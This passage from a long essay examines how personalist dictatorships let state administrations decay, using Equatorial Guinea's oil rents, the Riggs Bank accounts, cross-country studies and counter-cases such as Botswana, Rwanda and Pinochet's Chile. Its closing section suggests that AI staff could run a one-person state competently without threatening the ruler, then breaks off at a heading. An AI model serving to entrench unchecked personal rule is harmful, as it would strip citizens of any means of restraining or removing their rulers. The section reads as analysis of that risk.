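A government that lives on oil income can do without most of a tax system. Taxing a hundred thousand farmers and shopkeepers takes a large staff, while collecting from five oil companies takes only contracts, a bank account and a few people who can check how much oil leaves on the tankers. But a government without a tax system loses information, because tax registers record where people live and what they earn.

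A government that lives on oil can manage without healthy or educated workers. An offshore platform employs few people, and the companies can fly in specialists, so malaria among the country's farmers does not reduce the ruler's income. He doesn't need his citizens' consent either, because they cannot withhold oil that foreigners pump from under the sea. Zaire's coffee growers, by contrast, could sell to smugglers when the state paid them badly. The ruler can spend the oil money on guards and supporters.

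Suppose, as an invented example, that clinics cost the government 10 a year and raise the output of farms and shops by 50. A government that collects 30% of the extra output in tax gets 15 back, so the clinics pay for themselves. In Equatorial Guinea, taxes from outside the oil and gas sector came to 2.9% of non-oil-and-gas output in 2024, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). At that rate the government would get back less than 1.5. To raise more from the same farms and shops, it would first need a better tax administration.

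Chehabi and Linz apply similar reasoning to sultanistic regimes. They argue that such a regime can last in a complex society only if it draws large sums from sectors that need no big industrial workforce, modern administration or expansion of schooling. The best source is a resource produced by one or a few very profitable enterprises, especially where no strong elite competes for the money. Sugar can meet these conditions, as oil does. In Cuba and the Dominican Republic, even independent cane growers depended on the mills, and sugar exports had to pass through customs, so a ruler could control the trade at a few points.

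Oil income explains how a ruler can neglect his administration, but he could still spend the money on schools. It is also a better explanation for why a country never builds an administration than for why it loses one, and Equatorial Guinea had little left to lose.

### From aid to oil

Macías already lived on a kind of rent. Chehabi and Linz quote a judgement that money from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) largely sustained his dictatorship in its last years. When Obiang took over in 1979, he had few trained officials left, but Spain and other donors returned with aid. In 1985 the country adopted the CFA franc, which a regional central bank issues, so it no longer had to run its own currency.

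Obiang chose officials the way his uncle had. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004) found that many top officials belonged to his extended family. He appointed and dismissed ministers and judges, and in 2002 he claimed re-election with 97% of the vote.

Mobil, an American company that later became part of ExxonMobil, discovered a large offshore field in 1995 and began pumping oil the next year. According to the World Bank's *Country Economic Memorandum report on Equatorial Guinea 2025* (2025), output per head grew by an average of 40% a year between 1996 and 2004. Equatorial Guinea became the third-largest oil producer in sub-Saharan Africa, and by the late 2000s its output per head was about the same as Saudi Arabia's. Much of that output was the oil companies' profit, so the country received less than these figures suggest.

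### An account at Riggs Bank

Much of the government's share went to Riggs Bank in Washington. The Senate inquiry found that Equatorial Guinea's government, officials and their relatives had more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit there, and that by 2003 they were together the bank's largest customer, with balances ranging from $400 million to $700 million. Almost all the money paid into the main oil account came from oil companies, chiefly ExxonMobil. Withdrawals needed the signatures of Obiang and either his son Gabriel, the mines minister, or his nephew Melchor Esono Edjo, who was in charge of the treasury. Obiang alone could sign for two linked investment accounts.

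Most of the money in the oil account went to the regional central bank and paid government bills. But more than $35 million went to two companies that Riggs knew nothing about, in countries with bank secrecy laws. The investigators had reason to believe that Obiang controlled at least one of them. When the bank asked him about them in 2004, he said only that someone had authorised the transfers. He and his wife also controlled accounts that received nearly $13 million in cash over three years. The Riggs employee who managed the relationship sent more than $1 million of the country's oil money to a company his wife controlled, which a treasury with its own accountants might have noticed.

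The oil companies also did business with the president's family directly. ExxonMobil rented its compound from Obiang's wife and later from a company he controlled. Amerada Hess reported that 18 of its 28 leases in the capital, Malabo, were with people connected to the government or the family. One landlord was a fourteen-year-old relative of the president. Hess paid him and his mother $445,800. In 2003 a court ruled that the property belonged to someone else, and Hess began paying that person instead. About two months later a minister, who said the boy was his godson, asked why the boy's payments had stopped. By Hess's account, the minister telephoned the judge, who cancelled the order during the call.

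The committee's minority staff wrote the report, but both parties' staffs carried out the investigation with access to the bank's own records. The evidence is therefore strong on who could move the money but weaker on how much the family kept, because many payments to them were rent or fees for services they did provide. Global Witness noted when the report came out that American regulators had fined Riggs $25 million, and in 2005 the US Department of Justice also described significant mishandling of the accounts.

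### The cases against Teodorín Obiang

The president's son Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, known as Teodorín, was minister of agriculture and forestry during the boom, on an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. American prosecutors said he had accumulated more than $300 million in assets through corruption. In 2014 he settled their civil case without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to give up a mansion in Malibu, a Ferrari and some Michael Jackson memorabilia. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that $26.6 million of the proceeds would go towards Covid-19 vaccines and medical supplies for Equatorial Guinea.

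French courts convicted him of laundering money embezzled from his own country. In 2020 an appeal court upheld a suspended three-year prison sentence, a €30 million fine and the confiscation of his mansion on the Avenue Foch in Paris. France's highest court rejected his final appeal in 2021. He denied the charges throughout. Equatorial Guinea's government used its lawyers and claims of diplomatic immunity to try to protect the mansion, which he had bought for himself while he was a minister. During the investigation it claimed that the building was part of its embassy, and it took France to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2020 that the building had never had diplomatic status.

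### What the population received

UNDP ranks countries by human development, a combined measure of health, schooling and income. In 2023 Equatorial Guinea ranked 133rd, 24 places below its rank for income alone. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* provides the following figures, with income adjusted for differences in prices.

| Country, 2023 | Income per head | Life expectancy | Average years of schooling |
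|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $12,762 | 63.7 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | $12,654 | 72.3 | 6.8 |
| Eswatini | $9,919 | 64.1 | 8.7 |
| India | $9,047 | 72.0 | 6.9 |
| Bangladesh | $8,498 | 74.7 | 6.8 |

Iraq also depends on oil and has been through decades of war and sanctions, yet its people live almost nine years longer than Equatorial Guineans on the same income. High rates of malaria and HIV in Equatorial Guinea explain part of the gap. But Eswatini has a similar life expectancy even though HIV is more common there and income is lower.

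Schooling is better than the theory would predict. The World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2025) reports that in 2022 only 7.7% of people lived in households where no adult had completed primary school, and only 3% in households with a school-age child who was not enrolled. But some of the apparent progress is doubtful. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* shows average schooling rising from 5.9 years in 2019 to about 8 in 2022. The average among adults cannot have risen that much in three years, so the earlier figure probably came from different data.

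The state spends little on education and health. The government spent 0.9% of GDP on education in 2022, compared with 4.1% across sub-Saharan Africa, and 0.7% on health. Households devoted nearly a tenth of their spending to schools and medical care. According to P4H, a health financing network, patients paid more than 77% of all health spending themselves in 2021, the third-highest share in the world. P4H also cites a 2020 document in which the health ministry admitted that the sector's income and spending were unknown, and that this made it hard to draw up a budget.

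Child deaths have fallen steadily. UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea* estimates that 154.5 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2000, 95.3 in 2014 and 68.0 in 2024. The rate fell by about 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2014, which included most of the oil boom, and about as fast from 2014 to 2024, when output per head more than halved. UNICEF smooths its estimates from a small number of surveys, so the two periods may look more alike than they were. Even so, oil revenue does not seem to have determined how fast the rate fell. One of the best-documented improvements came from a malaria programme that the oil company Marathon and its partners largely funded on the island of Bioko. Immo Kleinschmidt and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths among young children there had fallen by almost two-thirds in four years.

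The government spent heavily on construction and, unlike Mobutu, left the country with good roads. It also built ports, airports and power lines, although 31% of people still lacked safe water in 2022 and 18% had no electricity. In 2023 its investment outside the oil and gas sector was more than twice its wage bill. According to internal Riggs documents, companies controlled by the president had a near-monopoly on construction. His family could therefore earn money from a new road but not from a nurse's salary, though roads are also easier to build than a health service when trained people are scarce.

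### Falling revenue and a new capital

Oil production fell from more than 300,000 barrels a day in the mid-2000s to about 80,000 in 2024. The economy is now smaller than it was in 2005, according to the IMF's *Third Review under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026), and it shrank by an estimated 6.4% in 2025. Oil and gas still supplied about four-fifths of government revenue in 2024.

If oil income removes a government's reason to collect taxes, losing that income should restore the reason, and to some extent it has. The government has simplified tax filing, reorganised customs and cancelled all existing customs exemptions outside the oil and gas sector. In the first half of 2025, revenue from outside that sector was 17% higher than a year earlier. The government is also trying to find out where its money is. A census in 2022 identified almost 1,100 government bank accounts, and a later count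 found fewer than 800.

The government has even had to consider what people will accept. It planned to raise fuel prices by 150 CFA francs a litre in 2025 and to compensate taxi drivers so that fares would not rise. One of the two drivers' groups said it would raise fares anyway, so the government postponed the increase and halved it.

These reforms came roughly ten years after revenue began to fall, and under a programme that could lead to an IMF loan, so the prospect of borrowing may have mattered as much as the need for taxes. The IMF expected tax revenue from the economy outside oil and gas to reach only 3.0% of that economy's output in 2026. The government also dropped a long-standing promise to publish officials' asset declarations, although its 2021 anti-corruption law requires publication.

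Obiang, now 84, was still president in October 2026 (Diarra, *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026*, 2026). Despite the lack of money, the government is moving the capital from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz, a new city in the mainland forest. The cabinet first met there in July 2026, and Obiang opened a session of parliament there two weeks later. Teodorín, the vice-president, coordinates the move and chairs the commission that allocates land in the city (Government of Equatorial Guinea, *El Ejecutivo refuerza la planificación urbana para consolidar la nueva capital administrativa*, 2026).

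Building work was still going on in November. Radio Macuto's *Ciudad de la Paz, capital de papel y funcionarios en Bata* (2026) reported that ruling-party employees were still living in Bata, on the coast, because the new capital lacked housing and services. Radio Macuto is hostile to the government, but the government's own accounts also describe a gradual move to an unfinished city.

### The Gulf monarchies and Botswana

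A government that lives on oil and gas income can build a capable administration or neglect it. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have lived on this income for decades, and life expectancy there is around 80. Their governments used the money to build hospitals, schools and ministries where there had been very few. Steffen Hertog's *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010) describes state companies in the Gulf that are profitable and well run because rulers protected their managers from political interference.

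The Gulf states still provide some support for the rentier argument. In *The Price of Wealth* (1997), Kiren Aziz Chaudhry found that Saudi Arabia let its tax administration wither during the oil boom of the 1970s while expanding services. Although oil income had removed the need for tax collectors, the state could still train new ones, and it later rebuilt much of the administration, introducing value-added tax at 5% in 2018 and raising the rate to 15% in 2020.

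Chehabi and Linz exempt the Arabian oil monarchies from their warning about rentier states because tradition binds the rulers. Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) offers a more concrete explanation: the ruling families share out the ministries and can remove a ruler, as Saudi princes did with King Saud in 1964. Obiang also gives posts to relatives, but he can dismiss them at will. The Gulf states also hired many foreign doctors, teachers and administrators, who had little prospect of taking power and whom the government could deport, so rulers had less need to sacrifice competence for loyalty. Money alone does not explain the difference, since Equatorial Guinea's output per head was for a time similar to Saudi Arabia's, though Kuwait and Qatar had far more to spend on each citizen.

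Botswana is the harder case for the theory, because it began with about as little as Equatorial Guinea. At independence in 1966 it had 22 university graduates and 12 kilometres of paved road. A single company, owned jointly by the state and the mining firm De Beers, produced its diamonds, so it met Chehabi and Linz's condition almost perfectly. Yet its government spent the income on schools, roads and clinics. In 2002 it began one of Africa's first national programmes of free HIV treatment, which needs working laboratories, reliable supplies and years of patient records.

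Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *An African Success Story* (2003), attribute Botswana's success to Tswana traditions that made chiefs answer to public assemblies, light colonial rule, and leaders who owned cattle and so wanted secure property rights. Botswana's first president, Seretse Khama, kept foreign officials in their posts until trained citizens could replace them, whereas Macías drove the Spanish out within months of independence. Botswana held competitive elections from the start, and the governing party left office after losing in 2024. But the country is still vulnerable to a fall in diamond income, and in 2025 it declared a public health emergency over medicine shortages.

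In both the Gulf and Botswana, the people who received the oil or diamond income had to take account of others who could remove them. Botswana had its rules in place before its first large diamond mine opened in 1971. The Gulf states built most of their administrations after the oil money arrived, so a country does not need a good administration before the income starts. In Equatorial Guinea, the money went to a ruler whom only a coup could remove.

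### Evidence for a resource curse

Comparisons across many countries support a narrow version of the rentier argument, that governments tax less when they have oil. In a 2009 study of 30 oil- and gas-producing countries, Bornhorst, Gupta and Thornton found that each extra percentage point of GDP in oil and gas revenue reduced other revenue by about 0.2 points.

There is less evidence that oil weakens administrations in general. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found little good support for that claim and pointed out a flaw in many of the tests behind it. Oil can raise a country's income within a few years, but a civil service takes decades to improve, so a country that strikes oil will look badly run for its income even if its administration has not changed. The same objection applies to Equatorial Guinea's 24-place gap in the UNDP ranking, though less so after thirty years of oil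 income. It does not apply to the comparison with Bangladesh, where people live longer on a lower income.

Weak administration may also lead rulers to seek oil income. Victor Menaldo argues in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that rulers who cannot tax their people have the strongest reason to invite oil companies in. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik found in 2006 that resource wealth slowed economic growth where institutions were poor but not where they were good. Their result concerns growth rather than administration, but it fits the contrast between Equatorial Guinea and Botswana.

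Equatorial Guinea's oil and gas revenue was 14.5% of GDP in 2024, which would lower other revenue by roughly 3% of GDP, based on the estimate by Bornhorst and colleagues. The country collected 3.4% of GDP from other sources, so without the effect of oil it would have collected a little over 6%, still far below the African average of about 16% for taxes alone. The estimate is an average from 30 countries and may be too low for one that depends so heavily on oil, but most of the shortfall probably has other causes. The most likely is that Macías had already destroyed the administration, and oil then allowed Obiang to rule for decades without rebuilding it.

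## How common the decay is, and which one-person regimes avoided it

Mobutu, Niyazov and Macías are well known partly because their governments failed so badly. Their cases show how personal rule can ruin an administration, but not how often it does. A few dozen of the world's dictatorships are personalist today, depending on the definition, and a fair test has to include the ones that never became notorious.

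### Growth under personalist rulers

No reliable count of decayed administrations exists. The broadest comparison of regimes, by Blattman and colleagues, is mainly about economic growth and covers up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. In their January 2026 revision, democracies grew by an average of 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. An extra percentage point of growth every year for fifty years makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise be. Growth varied much more among both kinds of dictatorship than among democracies, and some personalist regimes grew fast despite the low average.

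These averages alone do not show that personal rule slows growth, because personalist rulers may have taken over countries that were already in trouble. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated this equation:

y(c,t) = a·A(c,t) + p·P(c,t) + g₁·y(c,t−1) + … + g₄·y(c,t−4) + country(c) + year(t) + error(c,t)

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per head in country *c* and year *t*. *A* is 1 if the country is an autocracy and 0 if it is a democracy, while *P* is 1 only if it is a personalist autocracy. The coefficient *a* compares institutionalised autocracies with democracies, and *p* is the further difference that personalism makes. The country term controls for anything permanent about a country, such as its geography, and the year term controls for events that affected every country at once. Income in the previous four years controls for any slump before the change of regime. The estimate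 of *p* comes from countries that changed regime type, so a country under personal rule for the whole period adds almost nothing to it.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure personalism, so Blattman and colleagues tried six measures. The table gives *p* as a percentage of income per head in the first year. The shares in the third column follow from their summary statistics.

| Measure | What it mainly records | Share of autocratic years classed as personalist | Effect on income | Statistically significant? |
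|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner, power consolidation | Offices the ruler holds, relatives in office, freedom from party and army | 57% | −0.99% | Yes |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz, categories | Whether the regime is personalist or partly so | 45% | −0.64% | No |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz, yearly score | The ruler's hold over the security forces and party | 49% | +0.12% | No |
| Polity, executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | 36% | +0.06% | No |
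| V-Dem, presidentialism | Checks by courts, legislature and auditors | 50% | +0.23% | No |
| Henisz, veto players | Branches of government that can block a change of policy | 75% | −0.86% | Yes |

Only two of the six measures show a clear penalty. With Gandhi and Sumner's measure, the penalty is probably between 0.3% and 1.7% in the first year, and part of the loss carries into later years because the model includes past income. The estimate based on Geddes's categories is too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the same size, and it becomes statistically significant with some other sources of GDP data. The estimates from the other three measures are close to zero. Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies on any of the measures.

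Blattman and colleagues conclude from this that if dictatorship slows growth at all, the personalist kind is responsible. In an announcement from the Harris School of Public Policy (2025), Gehlbach attributes the difference to whether a government can make credible commitments. Few people will build a factory if one man can take it from them, as Mobutu took the foreign-owned businesses in 1973. By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, private but not public investment was about 4.5% lower under personalist rulers.

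Dictators can also report economic growth that didn't happen, as Niyazov's government did. Blattman and colleagues checked for this by comparing countries' reported GDP with satellite measurements of their light at night. They found no consistent sign that personalist regimes misreport GDP more than other autocracies.

### Why the measures disagree

The correlations between the six measures run from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. If two measures each classed half of all dictatorships as personalist, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that their classifications matched for 60 regimes out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. The six measures give conflicting results even for famous cases, including China under Mao and Iran under both the Shah and the clerics who replaced him.

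Much of the disagreement arises because power can be concentrated in one respect and not in another. A ruling party may be able to dismiss its leader in a country with no independent legislature or court. Henisz's measure would class that regime as personalist because no branch of government can block the leader, whereas Gandhi and Sumner's might not, because the party constrains him. Another dictator might tolerate an uncooperative legislature but choose every police chief himself. Different cut-offs also contribute to the disagreement. Three-quarters of the autocratic observations in Henisz's data have no veto player, so his measure separates these from the remaining quarter, while Polity's identifies a much smaller group at the extreme.

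Polity also gives the Congo no score for the years just after independence or for its collapse in the 1990s, so the data leave out one of the worst cases of decay during its worst years.

Gandhi and Sumner's measure has a correlation of only 0.25 with Henisz's, so the two compare rather different groups of countries. That makes their agreement on growth more persuasive, but their results on the state of the administration differ.

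### State capacity and the quality of government

Blattman and colleagues took their figures for state capacity from an index by Hanson and Sigman. Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset* documents the index's 21 indicators, which include tax revenue, the size of the police and army, how often the country takes a census, and experts' ratings of its public administration. The method treats each indicator as an imperfect sign of one underlying quantity, which it estimates from how the indicators vary together. The QoG Institute's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* lists scores for 170 countries between 1960 and 2015.

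By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, personalist and institutionalised autocracies hardly differ in state capacity. The estimated gap is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the margin of error. They don't clearly differ in tax revenue, school enrolment or child mortality either. Both score about 0.01 lower than democracies on state capacity.

By the veto-players measure, personalist autocracies do worse than institutionalised ones on all of these. Their capacity is 0.005 lower, and their ratio of tax revenue to GDP is about 2.3% lower, although the evidence for the tax difference is weaker. Primary enrolment is 1.3% lower, secondary enrolment is 2.7% lower and child mortality is 0.2% higher. The differences are small because the regressions control for the previous four years, but they would build up if the regime lasted for decades.

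The two sets of results suggest that a lack of formal checks harms public services more than a ruler who accumulates offices and promotes his relatives. Relatives in office raise a ruler's score on Gandhi and Sumner's measure, so if nepotism regularly ruined administrations, the results might have shown some sign of it. But nepotism is only one part of the measure, and the capacity index detects administrative decay only crudely. The index combines policing and soldiers with administration, so a country that expanded its security service while closing its hospitals, as Turkmenistan did, could keep much the same score.

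Charron and Lapuente (2010), in *Which Dictators Produce Quality of Government?*, came closer to measuring administration itself. They studied quality of government, meaning an efficient, uncorrupt bureaucracy and an impartial legal system, in more than 70 authoritarian countries from 1983 to 2003. They measured it with a World Bank index and with expert ratings that a private firm sells to investors. On average, single-party regimes and monarchies scored higher than personalist ones.

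The advantage of single-party regimes depended on the country's wealth, and they governed less well in poorer countries. Charron and Lapuente attribute this to what citizens ask for. A ruling party has branches, unions and youth groups through which people can make demands, but poor people tend to want jobs and immediate help more than a civil service that recruits by examination. Kings and generals have less need to listen, so the quality of their governments depends more on how long they expect to stay in power. For example, a king who expects his family to collect taxes for another fifty years has a reason to keep tax officials honest.

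These results link personal rule to bad administration more directly than the growth figures do, but they may be partly circular. An expert who knows that a president ignores the rules will probably rate his bureaucracy lower, even if its clinics are open. The definition of good government used here also includes impartiality, and a personalist ruler is by definition not bound by rules.

Elected leaders can weaken an administration in a similar way if they dominate their own party. *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* (Li and Wright, 2023) found that state administration became less impartial under such leaders, particularly when their party controlled the legislature. Politicians in an established party may protect the civil service because they will still be standing for election after the leader has gone, but those who owe their careers to the leader have less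 reason to protect it and often cannot organise without him.

In Hungary, after Viktor Orbán's victory in 2010, new laws let the government dismiss public employees without giving a cause, and it purged the top four levels of the central bureaucracy almost completely. But Hungary's public revenue did not fall significantly relative to its economy. Li and Wright likewise found that, across democracies, party personalism did not reduce the state's ability to raise revenue or control territory, because every leader needs both.

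### Whether weak states invite personal rule

A ruler may take over an administration that is already failing, in which case personal rule would be a result of its weakness as well as a cause. This possibility is worth taking seriously because most of the countries in Chehabi and Linz's study had a long history of foreign powers ignoring their independence. In 1922 a textbook of international law listed Cuba, Panama, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Nicaragua as "dependent states", and all five later had sultanistic rulers. American troops had occupied several of them.

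Weak institutions make it easier to remove limits on a ruler. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that personalism emerges when a dictator has some advantage over his allies. Allies with no party, army or civil service behind them, like the Congolese officials of 1965, are easy to dismiss.

The statistical work deals with part of this problem. The country term in Blattman and colleagues' equation accounts for a state that has always been weak, and their tests on state capacity also control for the country's capacity in the previous four years. These controls cannot fully account for a shock, such as a civil war, that brings a strongman to power and damages the administration at the same time. The number of useful cases is also limited, since by Gandhi and Sumner's measure only 34 democracies and 43 institutionalised autocracies became personalist in the whole period.

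Another study, Bizzarro's preliminary draft *Personalism and the economy*, finds that personalist leaders are good for growth under autocracy. Bizzarro scored 1,302 leaders who held office between 1967 and 2015. Personalist leaders often come to power after a crisis, so Bizzarro compared countries whose economies had been following similar paths before the new leader took office. Five years later, autocracies with a new personalist leader were growing up to four percentage points faster than those whose leader came from a party or the army. In democracies, having a personalist leader made no difference to growth.

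Some of that growth could still be recovery from a crisis that the matching did not fully capture. Bizzarro also uses "personalist" differently. The index records a leader's earlier career, the organisations behind him and the make-up of his cabinet, so King Abdullah II of Jordan, who inherited his throne, has one of the highest scores. An outsider can reach power without a party and still face people who can stop him. The study is therefore weak evidence about unchecked rule, but the contrast with Blattman and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on the definition of "personalist".

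The order of events within a country is at least as informative about the causes of decay. Zaire's administration recovered in Mobutu's first years and decayed later in his rule. Niyazov inherited a health service that worked, if poorly, and then dismissed much of its staff. Initial weakness cannot by itself explain either decline, though it better explains why nobody was in a position to stop them.

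### Pockets of competence

Li and Wright find that revenue and territorial control survive under personalist parties. Similarly, in dictatorships some offices stay efficient while others decay. Chehabi and Linz argue that a sultanistic regime cannot last without fairly modern transport, communications and police, and some civilian offices to bring in money.

A customs service is a good example. Its officers collect money the ruler can spend, but they command no troops, so their skill poses little danger to him. He also finds out quickly if they fail, because the payments stop, whereas he may never learn that a rural clinic has closed.

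Marcos kept his technocrats for a similar reason, since their plans helped bring in foreign loans. An able intelligence chief also protects the ruler, but the trade-off between loyalty and competence is most severe in such posts.

*Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-Building and Development in Africa* (2023), edited by Sam Hickey, compares such offices in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. Most were finance ministries, central banks and revenue authorities. Their performance depended heavily on whether the country's political leaders protected them, and it could fall when those leaders' calculations changed.

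Bringing in money does not guarantee that protection. Gécamines supplied about half of Zaire's revenue, but Mobutu and his associates stripped it anyway. Each of them gained immediately by taking money out of the company, while the benefits of maintaining its machinery would have come later and gone to whoever controlled it by then. A pocket of competence therefore needs a ruler who can restrain his own followers and who expects to still be in power when the investment pays off.

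Such offices do little for the rest of the administration and may even take its best staff, since they usually pay more. When a ruler starts to raid even these efficient offices, Chehabi and Linz take it as a sign that his regime has moved closer to the sultanistic extreme. A country with a good tax office but no working clinics has still suffered administrative decay in most of the state services its people need.

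### Rulers who built up the state

Some one-person regimes did more than protect a few offices. They are easy to misjudge, because a country can prosper under a dictator for reasons unrelated to him. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They found that autocrats whose countries grew faster than average were no more common than chance would predict, while those whose countries grew more slowly were more common. Under the supposedly successful autocrats, growth was not significantly different from before they took power. Fast growth is therefore poor evidence of a ruler's skill, and it is better to look at what his administration could do.

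#### The Dominican Republic under Trujillo

When Rafael Trujillo took over the Dominican state in 1930, it had recently emerged from an American occupation, and the United States still controlled its customs revenue. He ended that control in 1940 and paid off the foreign debt in 1947. In *Foundations of Despotism* (2003), the historian Richard Turits describes how Trujillo's officials reached rural areas that earlier governments had barely governed, giving peasants access to land in return for loyalty and settled farming. The larger state was also more capable of killing, and in 1937 Trujillo's soldiers murdered thousands of Haitians and Dominicans of Haitian descent in the borderlands.

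Chehabi and Linz see such state-building as a normal first stage, in which the ruler also subdues regional rivals. Sultanistic tendencies appear later, as his power grows. A ruler who has just seized a weak state needs tax collectors and provincial governors to defeat his rivals. Once those rivals are gone, he has less to gain from a strong administration and more to fear from it.

But the timing differed greatly. Mobutu's building phase lasted about eight years, while Trujillo's state could still tax and police the Dominican Republic when assassins killed him in 1961, after 31 years of his rule. By then his family owned much of the country's industry, which gave him some reason to maintain roads and ports and keep workers healthy. Ownership can't fully explain the difference, though, because Mobutu also owned a business empire and let the roads around it disintegrate.

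#### Stroessner's Paraguay

General Alfredo Stroessner ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, and scholars disagree about how to classify his regime. One Paraguayan political scientist concluded that Linz's concept of sultanism fitted it best. Chehabi and Linz decided against including it among sultanistic regimes, because the state and the army existed independently of Stroessner. Paraguay had fought several wars against its neighbours, which left it with a relatively professional army. Stroessner also governed through the Colorado Party, which was much older than his regime and had members throughout the country.

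The end of his rule supports their decision. In 1989 General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew Stroessner, whose son had married Rodríguez's daughter. The Colorado Party then won the first free elections, which no other ruling party did in Latin America's transitions from dictatorship. Mobutu's party had no comparable success without him.

Paraguay's administration outlasted Stroessner's long personal dictatorship and avoided a collapse like Zaire's, but it did far less for citizens than a capable state would have done. Public employees generally had to join the ruling party, senior officers profited from smuggling, and the state collected little tax.

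#### The last Shah's Iran

Mohammad Reza Shah brought well-trained officials into government after 1963, when he launched the reforms he called the White Revolution. Chehabi and Linz date the sultanistic phase of his rule from the same year, so the administration and his personal power grew together. The government sent conscripts with a secondary education to teach in villages, many of which had never had a school. Niyazov also put conscripts into public services, but to replace trained staff he had dismissed.

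The Shah's officials were better at carrying out decisions than at changing them. When oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, economists in the planning organisation warned that the economy could not absorb all the new money. The Shah overruled them and nearly doubled the spending in the five-year plan. Inflation rose, ships waited for months outside crowded ports, and by 1977 cities had power cuts. His arms purchases enriched the generals who handled them, which alienated many of their colleagues.

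Iran's administration survived the revolution of 1979, which ended the monarchy. The new rulers purged many officials but kept the ministries. In the 1980s they built a national network of rural clinics on a model that Iranian health officials had tested under the Shah. Iran under the Shah therefore combined oil income, a ruler whom his officials could not restrain and a growing body of trained staff.

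#### Pinochet's Chile

According to Blattman and colleagues, the different measures of personalism broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was a personalist dictatorship. Yet its administration continued to function. Infant deaths fell from about 66 per 1,000 births in 1973, the year of the coup, to below 20 by the mid-1980s, despite deep cuts in public spending. Chile already had an established health service, and the government directed much of its remaining spending to mothers and young children.

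In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros argues that Pinochet was less free to act alone than he appeared. The commanders of the navy, air force and police sat with the army's representative in the junta, which had to approve new laws unanimously. When Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, the other commanders would not help him overturn the result. If Barros is right, Chile is an exception to the pattern mainly because the measures misclassify it as one-person rule.

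#### Kagame's Rwanda

Paul Kagame's rebel army, the armed wing of the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), took control of Rwanda in 1994 at the end of the genocide. Many of the country's trained officials, doctors and teachers were dead or had fled, so he started with an administration in about as bad a condition as the one Macías left in Equatorial Guinea. He has been president since 2000, and in 2024 he won another term with an official 99% of the vote.

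Rwanda rebuilt its administration under Paul Kagame. A new revenue authority helped raise tax collection from about 10% of GDP around 2000 to about 15% by the late 2010s. Most people joined a public health insurance scheme. Deaths before the age of five fell from 196 per 1,000 births in the 2000 household survey to 45 in the 2019–20 survey. Foreign aid paid for much of this, but aid also kept Macías and Mobutu in power without producing similar improvements.

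Since 2006, Rwanda's district mayors have signed yearly contracts with President Kagame that set targets for things like roads, harvests and insurance coverage. The government ranks the districts publicly, and mayors who do badly can lose their jobs. So Kagame learns of some failures that Niyazov would never have heard about. The contracts also encourage officials to force people to comply and exaggerate results. During a campaign against thatched roofs around 2011, local officials demolished some families' homes before replacements were ready.

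Some of Rwanda's published achievements are doubtful. The government reported that poverty fell between 2011 and 2014, but the Financial Times analysed the survey data in 2019 and concluded that it had probably risen. The government rejected that analysis, and the World Bank stood by the official figures. The evidence that child deaths fell is stronger, because foreign specialists helped with the surveys and the interviewers asked mothers directly instead of relying on officials' reports.

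The political scientist Benjamin Chemouni attributes the effort to the leadership's insecurity. The RPF drew its core support from Tutsi refugees, a small minority, and was unlikely to win over the majority by appealing to ethnic loyalty. Its leaders came to see visible progress as a way to stay in power. Rwanda also lacked large mineral or oil revenues that could have paid for a different strategy. David Booth and Frederick Golooba-Mutebi argued in 2012 that the party's control of its own companies also helped, because the party could fund politics centrally and punish individual officials who stole.

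### What the exceptions have in common

In most of these countries, officials worked alongside an organisation that did not depend entirely on the ruler. Paraguay had its party, Chile had its armed services, and the Gulf monarchies had ruling families. People who expect such an organisation to outlast the ruler have a reason to keep the state working, and some means of doing so.

Whether anybody actually restrained or removed a ruler is a fairer test of checks on his power than whether he had an organisation behind him. Almost every ruler has some sort of organisation behind him, so counting it as a hidden check would make it impossible to disprove the claim that truly personal rule always ruins an administration. One of Stroessner's own generals overthrew him, and Pinochet's fellow commanders refused to keep him in office. The Shah's officials never managed anything comparable, and he fell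 to a mass uprising. Kagame's position is less clear, since the RPF is a disciplined party with an army behind it, but several of its founders fled abroad after falling out with him. One of them, the former intelligence chief Patrick Karegeya, was found murdered in a South African hotel on New Year's Day 2014.

Iran and Rwanda are therefore the strongest evidence that an administration can still work when officials cannot easily stop the ruler. Both rulers wanted things that only capable officials could deliver. The Shah wanted to make Iran an industrial and military power, and Kagame needed results to make up for his narrow support. Both also had, or trained, enough people to do the work. Mobutu, by contrast, could rely on foreign loans, mines and foreign troops to stay in power while his administration failed.

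## Which causes of decay AI staff would remove

Most personalist rulers, unlike the Shah and Kagame, lacked able people to carry out their plans because they feared such people, failed to pay them or had driven them abroad. AI staff might carry out such a ruler's plans competently without threatening him, and this is the main reason to think that a one-person state backed by AI could keep a working administration.

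### Ruling without officials

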